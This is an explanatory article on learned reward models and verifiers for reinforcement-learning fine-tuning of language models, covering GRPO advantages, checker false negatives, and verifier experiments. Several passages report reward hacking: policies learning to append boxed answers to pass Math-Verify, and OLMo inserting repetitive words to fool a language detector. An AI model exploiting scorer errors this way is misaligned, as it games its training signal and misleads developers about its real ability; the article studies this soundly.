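# Learned Reward Models for Reasoning Tasks Without an Automatic Answer Checker

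## What a reward model does in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This makes the model good at continuing a document but unreliable at answering questions, so they train it further to make it useful, a step called fine-tuning. In one form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

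For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20, where a program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. Lambert contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no answer key, so a scorer has to judge clarity, accuracy and completeness. For tasks of that kind, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring.

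### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, the policy samples several responses, called rollouts. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. On a hard mathematics question, two out of sixteen might reach the right answer. The scorer assigns a reward to each rollout, the algorithm updates the policy's weights, and the slightly changed policy generates the next batch.

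Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, reduces the update to the direction of weight change that would make a given response more probable, multiplied by a number for how good that response was. The weights move in that direction if the number is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. They move further when the number is further from zero.

The reward model supplies only this second quantity. It usually gives one score to a whole response, and that score affects every token equally, including those in a harmless mistake. The score comes with no correction or explanation, so the policy can learn about good reasoning only from which of its own attempts scored higher.

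Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning requires scoring a great many responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a run of 10,400 training steps with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million scored responses. People cannot read that many, so the scorer has to be automatic. That run used a rule-based checker, a program that accepts or rejects a response by fixed rules.

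### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If every rollout for a prompt earns 1, there is nothing to prefer. Algorithms therefore convert each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout lies above or below what the policy could expect on that prompt. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expectation with an additional network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with something much cheaper, the average reward of all the rollouts sampled for the same question, the one being scored included. The method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

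A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Take a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. Ignoring ε, the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes the first and fourth responses more likely and the second and third less likely, by equal amounts. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Conventions differ, as *OR Else* (2026) points out; dividing by one less than that number gives ±0.87 here, with the same signs.)

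Several things follow from the formula, and they matter more for a learned reward than for a program's yes or no.

The advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards within the group. Giving a correct answer a reward of 10 instead of 1 leaves them unchanged. If a reward model returns 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 0.01 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for the gap between right and wrong answers. A slight and possibly meaningless difference in the reward model's scores can therefore change the policy as much as a well-founded one.

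When all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, reports that such groups are common even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Questions that are far too easy or far too hard for the current policy produce these groups.

Lopsided groups, however, get large advantages. With one correct rollout among sixteen, that rollout's advantage is about +3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, drops the division by the standard deviation to avoid this bias. Lambert is not sure the change is worthwhile, since a single success on a very hard question may be the most useful example for the policy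 to learn from.

### When the score is wrong

Gupta and Joshi separate the reward that the designer intends from the reward that the scorer actually emits. A false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward. A false negative is a correct response that the scorer rejects. Because GRPO compares rollouts with each other, one mistake changes the advantages of the whole group. Suppose again that the first and fourth of four rollouts are correct:

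| What the scorer does | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Scores all four correctly | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Rejects the fourth (false negative) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accepts the second (false positive) | 1, 1, 0, 1 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| Accepts everything | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, the update discourages a correct response and the two wrong ones equally, and in the third row, it reinforces a wrong response and the two correct ones equally.

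What counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. A solution that reaches the correct final answer through two cancelling mistakes deserves its reward if the aim is a correct answer, but is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a choice that someone has to make, and for explanations and proofs the choice is almost unavoidable.

Since the reward can be wrong, researchers who audit a training run use two scores. The proxy reward drives the training. The oracle reward is a more trusted score of the same responses, perhaps from human experts or a much stronger judge, and is not used to update the policy. Reward hacking is when a policy raises its proxy reward by exploiting the scorer's errors, without doing the task any better. Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means higher quality. *Scaling Laws for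 Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied it with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The standard brake on this is the KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the starting model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy, the reference model, and measure how differently the two distribute probability over responses. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

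D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy assigns to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, and the sum runs over all responses. The divergence is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. Training maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence, where the developer sets β. PPO implementations traditionally subtract this penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts it directly into the training objective.

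*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the optimal policy under this trade-off. The policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the starting model, and one scores 1 and the other 0. Under the optimal policy, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

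No term in that expression measures correctness. A response that gets its point through a scoring error gains as much probability as a correct one, so the penalty limits both useful learning and reward hacking. Practice varies considerably. The GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. The reasoning run in *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied to recent drift rather than total drift.

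### From human preferences to programs, and partly back

Researchers began using reward models for goals that people can recognize but cannot write down. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games and asked which clip was better. They trained a network to predict these choices and used its predictions to train the agent. From 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, starting with tasks such as summarization.

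*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the policy against that reward model on another 31,000 prompts, using PPO with a KL penalty. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

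Mathematics and code did not need human preferences because a program could check the result, but the move away from learned reward models came in stages. The first GRPO run, in *DeepSeekMath*, still used a learned reward model, trained on labels from rule-based checks of the answers. GRPO training with that reward model on about 144,000 questions raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

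Later in 2024, *Tulu 3*, an open post-training recipe, removed the reward model from this stage and named the resulting method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A response earned 10 points if a program found it correct and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can test. The developers also tried adding a preference reward model's scores to the program's score. Using the program's score alone gave better results on school mathematics, and the combination seemed to make results noisier. This was one experiment with one general-purpose reward model, on tasks where the program was already reliable, so it is weak evidence about tasks where no program can check the answers.

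DeepSeek-R1 made training with rule-based rewards famous. With these rewards alone, its first-stage model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek deliberately avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computation and complicates the process. It still used preference-trained reward models for general requests.

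RLVR works where answers can be checked, but developers also wanted its gains in medicine, science and writing. They have therefore returned to learned rewards for reasoning, in several forms that InstructGPT's developers did not use. Lambert dates the growth of one form, scoring against written criteria, to late 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek's objection still applies to all of these forms, because a learned scorer has errors that a policy has many chances to find over millions of rollouts.

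### What is available when no program can check

A conventional check needs something trustworthy to compare the response with, such as an answer key or a set of tests, and a procedure for making the comparison. Reasoning tasks without an automatic checker lack the procedure, and many lack the answer key too. The kind of reward that is possible depends largely on what each task does have.

Some tasks come with a free-form reference answer, which a correct response may word differently or write in another notation. A program that compares strings can fail to match even "1/2" with "0.5", and a sentence naming the cause of a patient's symptoms can be written in far more ways than a fraction. A learned verifier, a language model that judges whether a response is correct, can compare the response with the reference answer. Another option, which needs no judge, is to use as the reward the probability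 that the policy itself gives to the reference answer after its own reasoning.

Other tasks offer only comparisons between responses. There is no reference answer for an explanation of opportunity cost, but a reader can often tell which of two explanations is better. Each judgment gives a preference pair, and a reward model trained on many such pairs can learn to score responses. InstructGPT used the same method, which here is applied to comparisons of reasoning.

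For a third group of tasks, experts or language models can write criteria for a good answer. For example, an answer to a physics question about a closed system might have to state that total mechanical energy is the same before and after an event, and might lose marks for leaving out the assumption that friction is negligible. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet.

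Proofs need separate treatment because the question already contains the conclusion, so matching the last line against a reference doesn't show whether the proof is correct. Each step has to be checked. A program can do this when the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, whose core program verifies every inference. Gupta and Joshi note that even then, the program certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the formal statement captures the intended problem. A person or a model has to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

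These categories overlap. One of the prompts that Lambert reproduces for generating science rubrics takes a reference answer as input, so a developer with a free-form answer can turn it into criteria. Developers can also collect preferences between two proofs. The choice often depends on what evidence a developer can afford to collect for tens of thousands of prompts.

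## Correct answers that programmatic checkers reject

When rule-based checkers for mathematics make mistakes, they usually reject correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. However, the checkers rejected 14% of correct responses on average. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. These false negatives come from ordinary programming decisions about how to find an answer in a response and compare it with the reference answer.

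### Extract, normalize, compare

*Learning to Correct* (2026), which trains models over several attempts at a problem, uses a typical checker for MATH questions. The program extracts the last boxed expression from the response, normalizes it and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. The reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise.

Checkers rely on a formatting convention to extract the final answer. Prompts usually ask for it inside `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the checker searches for that pattern. If a response ends "so the probability is one half" without a box, the checker may find no answer to compare. Conventions also differ between checkers. A reward parser in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, looks for the policy's answer between answer tags and the reference answer inside a box.

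Long reasoning makes it harder to extract the final answer. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that long responses contain intermediate results, and sometimes conclusions that the model later overturns, so a search pattern can pick out the wrong expression. Extraction can also alter the correct expression. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), one widely used checker could drop the exponent when parsing a boxed a², leaving a.

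Normalization then puts the answer into a standard form. Chen and colleagues describe a full version for mathematics, which would repair small syntax errors, unify notation, simplify the algebra and reconcile physical units. Actual rule sets do only part of this. Huang and colleagues give examples of equivalent answers that rules can fail to match, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90°. Rules written for LaTeX can also fail to match "one hundred" with "100". Skywork's developers found that parsing the reference answer sometimes altered the expression, so they first compared the policy's parsed answer with the unparsed reference and ran the full comparison only if that failed.

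The equivalence test may compare strings, compare numbers within a tolerance, or use an algebra library such as SymPy to check whether two expressions are equal. It can also end without a verdict. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, which wraps the Math-Verify library, returns an error if either expression fails to parse. According to a comment in the code, the order of the two answers matters and the reference must come first. The order would make no difference if the program tested mathematical equivalence.

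A mathematics checker's rules may not apply at all to other subjects. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Math-Verify correctly judged 86.7% of responses to mathematics questions. On classification questions, such as whether a product review is positive or negative, its F1 score was zero, meaning it approved none of the correct responses. Math-Verify is unsuited to those questions, but a developer who extends RLVR to new subjects without changing the checker would get much the same result.

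### How much depends on the checker

Counting false negatives normally requires someone to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a final period or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction larger. Any rejection of these rewrites is therefore an error. The audit also used rewrites that do change the meaning, to test for false positives, and collected 307,420 verdicts in total from four checker configurations.

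| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted, in categories it claims to handle | Accepted, over all 31,266 equivalent rewrites | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | about 87% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| String, then numeric, then symbolic test | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode (the default) | 79.9% | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
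| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | about 42% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

The first column of percentages shows the audit's main result, a spread from 53.8% to 95.2%. Xin describes the inputs as identical, which is not quite right because the audit scores each checker only on the categories it is stated to handle, and two of the four handle fewer. The second column corrects for this using the audit's own category figures. The corrected spread is about as wide, but the string normalizer no longer scores higher than the three-stage checker.

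Most of the failures have little to do with mathematics. Both Math-Verify configurations accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject the same expression followed by a period or a line break. The two configurations disagree on 49.9% of the rewrites, so changing one setting in the library would change the reward for about half of them. The three-stage checker crashed, timed out or could not parse the input on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, and correctly accepted the rest. It also accepted some wrong answers, because its numeric test tolerates a relative error of one in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

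Xin counts boxes, units and introductory words separately, because a checker isn't defective for rejecting a boxed answer if its developers never said it would handle one. Three of the configurations accepted between 0% and 75.1% of correct boxed answers, and between 28.2% and 48.9% of correct answers that began with "The answer is".

These percentages do not predict how many correct rollouts a training run would lose, because real policies don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often and Xin trained no models. The audit is better evidence about what causes false negatives, and it suggests that developers could remove many of these errors by cleaning up strings before comparing them.

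### What the policy learns from a rejection

In the earlier group of four rollouts, rejecting the correct fourth response gave it an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones, while the first got +1.73. Suppose both correct responses reach one half by the same reasoning and differ only in the period after the fourth's answer, which causes the checker to reject it. The policy can then learn only about punctuation from the difference between their rewards.

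If the fourth response had been the only correct one, rejecting it would have left the group with no signal. This is a particular risk on hard questions, where few rollouts are correct.

Some developers deliberately include format in the reward. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) gives 1 for a boxed correct answer, −0.5 for a boxed wrong answer and −1 for an answer without a box. The paper's algorithm listing uses PPO, but under GRPO, a group with one boxed correct response, two boxed wrong ones and one unboxed correct one would have advantages of +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1, respectively. The update would therefore discourage the unboxed correct response three times as strongly as each wrong one. However, if the prompt asked for a box, the unboxed response failed to follow an instruction, and a policy that learns to use the box makes every later answer easier to check.

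In effect, the policy is trained both to do the task and to write answers in forms the checker can parse. Gupta and Joshi, citing the *xVerify* paper, report that policies learned to append `\boxed{}` to their responses to pass Math-Verify.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced one fault into an otherwise accurate checker and used it to train two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers. In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers that contained `\[`, a LaTeX marker that the models often used when the checker had no fault. The models stopped using the marker and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker, but took longer.

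In a more extreme experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer in English, which at first meant nearly all the correct responses. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, after which its arithmetic improved. OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive words that caused the language-detection program to misclassify the response. Both behaviors earned the reward, though nobody had asked for them. The policies could adapt because the checker still accepted correct answers in some form. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects everything in some domain, the policy gets no useful signal there.

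Format learning also makes it harder to tell how much a policy's reasoning has improved, because the programs that score benchmarks have the same weaknesses as the ones that supply rewards. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for producing any boxed expression, right or wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. That proportion may not hold for other models, because the same model also improved with random rewards, and according to Gupta and Joshi those gains were small or absent in the Llama and OLMo2 families. *Same Answer, New Box* also cites a study that scored models in two ways over the course of reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose far more when the scorer counted only answers in the trained format than when it was lenient about format.

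### Answers with many correct forms

A policy can learn to put its answer in a box or leave out a period much more easily than it can learn which of many equivalent formulas a checker will recognize. Developers have therefore preferred questions whose answers are easy to compare, mainly numbers and multiple-choice letters. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that this preference has left training sets and benchmarks short of the kind of answer that working scientists produce.

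Their benchmark, PrincipiaBench, has 2,158 problems in mathematics, physics and engineering. (The paper's introduction gives 2,558, but its account of the filtering leads to the smaller number.) Each answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. Some of the problems come from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with the answer options removed. Models generally scored 10 to 20% lower on these problems than on the versions with options. OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 57.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 53.7%. Some drop is to be expected, since a formula is harder to guess than a letter. But in one example in the paper, Qwen3-235B had used the options to work backwards to the answer, and without them it made false assumptions and got the problem wrong.

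Removing the options also removes the easy check. Aggarwal and colleagues show three correct answers that Math-Verify rejected:

- The reference contained the product of 1/(2π) and 1/(1+v²), and the response wrote the same thing as 1/(2π(v²+1)).
- The reference was −4ni, with the imaginary unit i in upright type, and the response was −4in.
- The reference was an infinite product over n, introduced by the words "The generating function is". The response gave the same product over m, without the words.

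They then compared Math-Verify with o3 as a judge. They sampled 200 cases where the two disagreed, 100 in which only Math-Verify accepted the answer and 100 in which only o3 did. Two people labeled each case, with "I don't know" as an option, and they agreed on 168. o3 was right in 94.05% of those cases and Math-Verify in the other 5.95%.

Math-Verify's 94% error rate applies only to this sample of disagreements, which excludes cases where both methods were right or both were wrong. The paper's precision and recall figures show that Math-Verify rejected a correct answer in 70 of the 168 cases and accepted a wrong one in 88. Because of the equal sampling, these counts can't show which mistake is more common in practice. They do show that the near-perfect precision Huang and colleagues measured on simpler answers can't be taken for granted here.

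The choice of checker made a large difference in training. Aggarwal and colleagues built the Principia Collection, 248,748 synthetic questions with answers of the same six types. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on this collection and on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The scores below are averages over PrincipiaBench and several numerical and multiple-choice benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 13.31.

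| Training questions | Reward from Math-Verify | Reward from GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.67 | 30.45 |
| Principia Collection | 16.30 | 31.80 |

The program was nearly as good as the large model when answers were numerical, but most of the benefit of training disappeared when they were complex. The policy trained with Math-Verify on the Principia Collection fell from 12.5% to 5.5% on the 2024 AIME problems, although every AIME answer is an integer. False negatives probably explain part of this, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of false positives. The comparison may also favor GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, because it wrote the questions and supplied the reference answers by majority vote over eight attempts.

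Replacing the program with a model did not always help. A third run on the Principia Collection used rewards from general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers. Its verdicts had matched the human annotators' on 82.74% of the 168 disputed cases, against 5.95% for Math-Verify, but the policy trained with general-verifier scored 9.54, lower than before training.

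## Learned verifiers that compare an answer with a reference

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced general-verifier, the model that did harm in that last experiment, to replace rule-based checkers in subjects such as physics and finance. In the paper's own training runs, policies trained with general-verifier were slightly better than those trained with Math-Verify.

### What the verifier reads and returns

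A learned verifier receives a question, its reference answer and the policy's response, and judges whether the response matches the reference. It does not have to solve the question itself. In the first version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that judging a response against a reference is usually easier than judging it without one, which they consider as hard as finding the response's first mistake.

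The verifier needs the question because two expressions can be equivalent in one context and different in another. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question on the work done in pushing a box, with the reference answer 4.9 J. The response 4.9 N·m is correct because a joule is a newton-meter of work. But a newton-meter can also be a unit of torque, and only the question shows which quantity the answer describes. A rule-based checker rejected this response, and general-verifier accepted it.

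Verifiers differ in how much of the response they read. General-verifier receives a final answer that a program has already extracted, so the policy can still lose its reward if it doesn't put the answer in a box. Su and colleagues trained a verifier that reads the last non-empty line. xVerify, from Chen and colleagues, reads the whole response and finds the final answer itself.

The verifiers also differ in whether they output reasoning before a verdict. general-verifier is generative and produces reasoning in text before it outputs true or false. xVerify is discriminative and outputs only its verdict. Su and colleagues call their verifier generative because it is a language model predicting a token, but it outputs only that token, which is a verdict without reasoning.

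A yes-or-no verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0. The alternative is a soft reward, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the probabilities that the verifier assigns to the two verdicts. In the later version of their paper, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, define it as

r = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the verifier assigns 0.6 to "yes", 0.3 to "no" and the remaining 0.1 to other tokens, the soft reward is 0.67. The binary reward would be 1 or 0, depending on which token the verifier sampled.

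Using the probability of "yes" as a score goes back at least to *Generative Verifiers* (2024), which fine-tuned a model to answer whether a solution was correct. A second version wrote out its reasoning before the final "yes" or "no". The paper used the scores to pick the best of several solutions, without using a reference answer or training the policy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the share that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%.

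A soft reward lets GRPO learn even from a group in which every response is wrong. Because GRPO enlarges small differences, soft rewards of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 produce the same advantages as if the fourth response were the only correct one. This helps if the fourth response is closer to the reference, but if the difference is noise, GRPO trains the policy on that noise.

### Training a small verifier on a larger model's verdicts

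A large general-purpose model can compare answers without special training, but calling one for every rollout takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore often train a smaller model to reproduce the grades that a large model gave to a fixed set of responses.

Su and colleagues took 40,000 questions and ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, sampling four responses per question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the teacher, compared each response with the reference and labeled it correct or incorrect. This gave 160,000 labeled examples, on which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the label. They call the result RM-7B. No person labeled any of the training data. (The 2026 version says that all 40,000 questions came from college exams, and the 2025 version says that half were school mathematics.)

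The responses came from a policy still in training, so they varied in quality and included its formatting errors. Su and colleagues expected this to make the verifier more robust than training on one fixed model's responses. They left these questions out of the main experiments, so RM-7B never graded answers to questions it had trained on.

The fine-tuning loss is cross-entropy, which for a label c (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and a predicted probability p is

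−[c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p)]

If the teacher accepts seven out of ten responses that the smaller model cannot tell apart, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.7. The soft reward therefore estimates how likely the teacher is to accept a response. A half-correct answer might score 0.5, but so might a fully correct answer that the teacher judges inconsistently.

The teacher's grades seem good. Su and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o's and found a Cohen's kappa above 0.87 on the college questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning they always agree. Both models also agreed strongly with human annotators on 500 responses. The reference answers were short, averaging about four words for the college questions, and Su and colleagues leave longer references and proofs to future work.

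Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight candidate solutions for each question in a collection drawn from the web, and Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on Gemini's verdicts and written reasoning to create general-verifier. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, general-verifier accepted 78.7% and Math-Verify accepted 22.2%. The test included no answers that Gemini had rejected, so a verifier that approved everything would score 100%.

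Chen and colleagues relied more on human annotators. They collected responses from 19 language models on 24 datasets and had GPT-4o label each one twice, using a different prompt each time. Annotators then checked the training examples whose two labels differed, along with the harder math problems, and labeled every test example. To vary the form of the data, the researchers generated three to five equivalent versions of each mathematical reference answer and used more than 1,000 patterns to reword the sentences that state a final answer. The final training set had 43,204 examples.

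On the test set, the smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave the right verdict 96.9% of the time. GPT-4o was right 96.4% of the time when it answered directly and 97.0% when it reasoned first, which cost about 54% more. Written reasoning therefore adds little accuracy for answers like these. The small model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 94.6% to 91.9% when the questions came from unfamiliar datasets.

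### What training with a learned verifier has gained

Su and colleagues ran the broadest test, using ExamQA, which has 638,000 college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and civil engineering. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the policy had to write its own answers. The table shows the percentage of 6,000 test questions that the trained policies answered correctly. REINFORCE is a simple algorithm that weights each update by the reward, and RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

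| Source of the reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| 72B teacher, binary | 26.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| 72B teacher, soft | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| RM-7B, binary | 27.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| RM-7B, soft | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |

The policy scored 15.0% before training and 23.1% after supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers. The teacher scored only 22.6% when it answered the questions itself, so a model can usefully grade answers to questions that it mostly gets wrong. With REINFORCE, the soft reward from RM-7B beat exact match by 6 to 8 points in every group of subjects, with the largest gain in the humanities.

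Soft rewards beat binary ones in all six comparisons in the table, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. The results are less consistent in the first version of the paper, which used REINFORCE++ where the later version used GRPO. In the first version, the teacher's soft rewards gave 28.8% and its binary rewards 30.3%, while RM-7B's soft and binary rewards gave about equal results. On school mathematics, soft and binary rewards gave results within a point of each other for every algorithm. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier is nearly certain about mathematical answers, which makes its soft rewards almost binary.

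A graded reward between 0 and 1 can work less well than a binary one. Su and colleagues also tried a rule-based soft reward that measures how many words the response and the reference share. With REINFORCE, it gave 20.3%, lower than the 24.2% for exact match, possibly because correct answers lost reward for containing extra words.

Fine-tuning the verifier made a large difference with some algorithms. Without it, policies trained with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier scored 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO, both worse than before training. With GRPO, the same verifier gave about the same result as the 72B teacher (27.1% against 27.0%). Su and colleagues think the small model gives correct responses very low probabilities. GRPO would compensate by enlarging the small differences between rewards. But low rewards for correct answers should mainly slow learning, and the fall from 15.0%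 to 0.3% with RLOO suggests that the rewards also favored some wrong answers.

RM-7B's advantage over exact match grew with more training data. When the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the policy's accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with RM-7B but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact match. The extra questions evidently made the policy worse when the reward was unreliable, though the experiment does not show what the policy learned instead.

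There are two reasons to discount the size of these gains: exact match is a weak baseline for free-form answers and, more seriously, the 72B teacher also graded the test answers. A policy trained on rewards from the teacher, or from a smaller model that imitates it, learns to match the teacher's grading, including its mistakes. On benchmarks outside ExamQA, the policy trained with RM-7B beat the one trained with exact match by only 1.0 point in mathematics (50.6% against 49.6%) and 2.3 points on general questions (34.0% against 31.7%).

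Other direct comparisons have also found small gains. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 120 steps on the same questions with either general-verifier or Math-Verify. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, the policy scored 60.1% when trained with general-verifier and 58.1% with Math-Verify. The gains were 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.4 on both SuperGPQA and mathematics. These gains are modest given that, of the answers Gemini labels correct, general-verifier accepts more than three times as many as Math-Verify. Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward instead of Math-Verify improved results by only 0.8 points.

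A learned verifier may help more by letting developers train on questions they would otherwise have to leave out. Ma and colleagues compared training on their full collection of about 230,000 questions with training on its mathematics questions alone. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 34.2% on SuperGPQA with the full collection and 29.8% with only the mathematics questions. This difference is much larger than the one between verifiers.

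Ma and colleagues combined the verifier's verdict with penalties for format and length. A response without an extractable answer received −0.5. A correct one received 1 minus 0.05 for each unit by which its answer's length differed from the reference's, with the penalty capped at 0.5. This discourages long answers, but a correct answer in a full sentence can receive half as much as the same answer in two words.

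### Consulting a model only after a rule rejects

Rule-based checkers are rarely wrong when they accept a mathematical answer. This suggests running the checker on every response and a model only on those the checker rejects, which takes less compute than running the model on all of them. The model is then needed only to recover false negatives.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier for this purpose. They also ran the audit that found 38.5% of rejected responses to be correct. They counted a response as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake.

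Xu and colleagues also measured how often the rule-based checker rejected correct answers during training on 5,000 difficult questions. By the end, about half of the questions had produced at least one correct rollout that the checker rejected. Early in training, 50% of the prompts had no rollout that the checker marked correct, compared with 35% when language models judged the answers. About 15% of the prompts therefore gave the policy nothing to learn from, even though it had answered them correctly at least once.

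Adding TinyV to the rules raised scores by up to 10% on HardVerify-Math, Xu and colleagues' benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to check. Gupta and Joshi put the overall gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. They also point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, which is the main risk of rechecking responses that the rules rejected.

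Huang and colleagues studied both the benefit and the risk of using learned verifiers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 responses and had GPT-4o label them. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (kappa of 0.93). They then measured each checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts.

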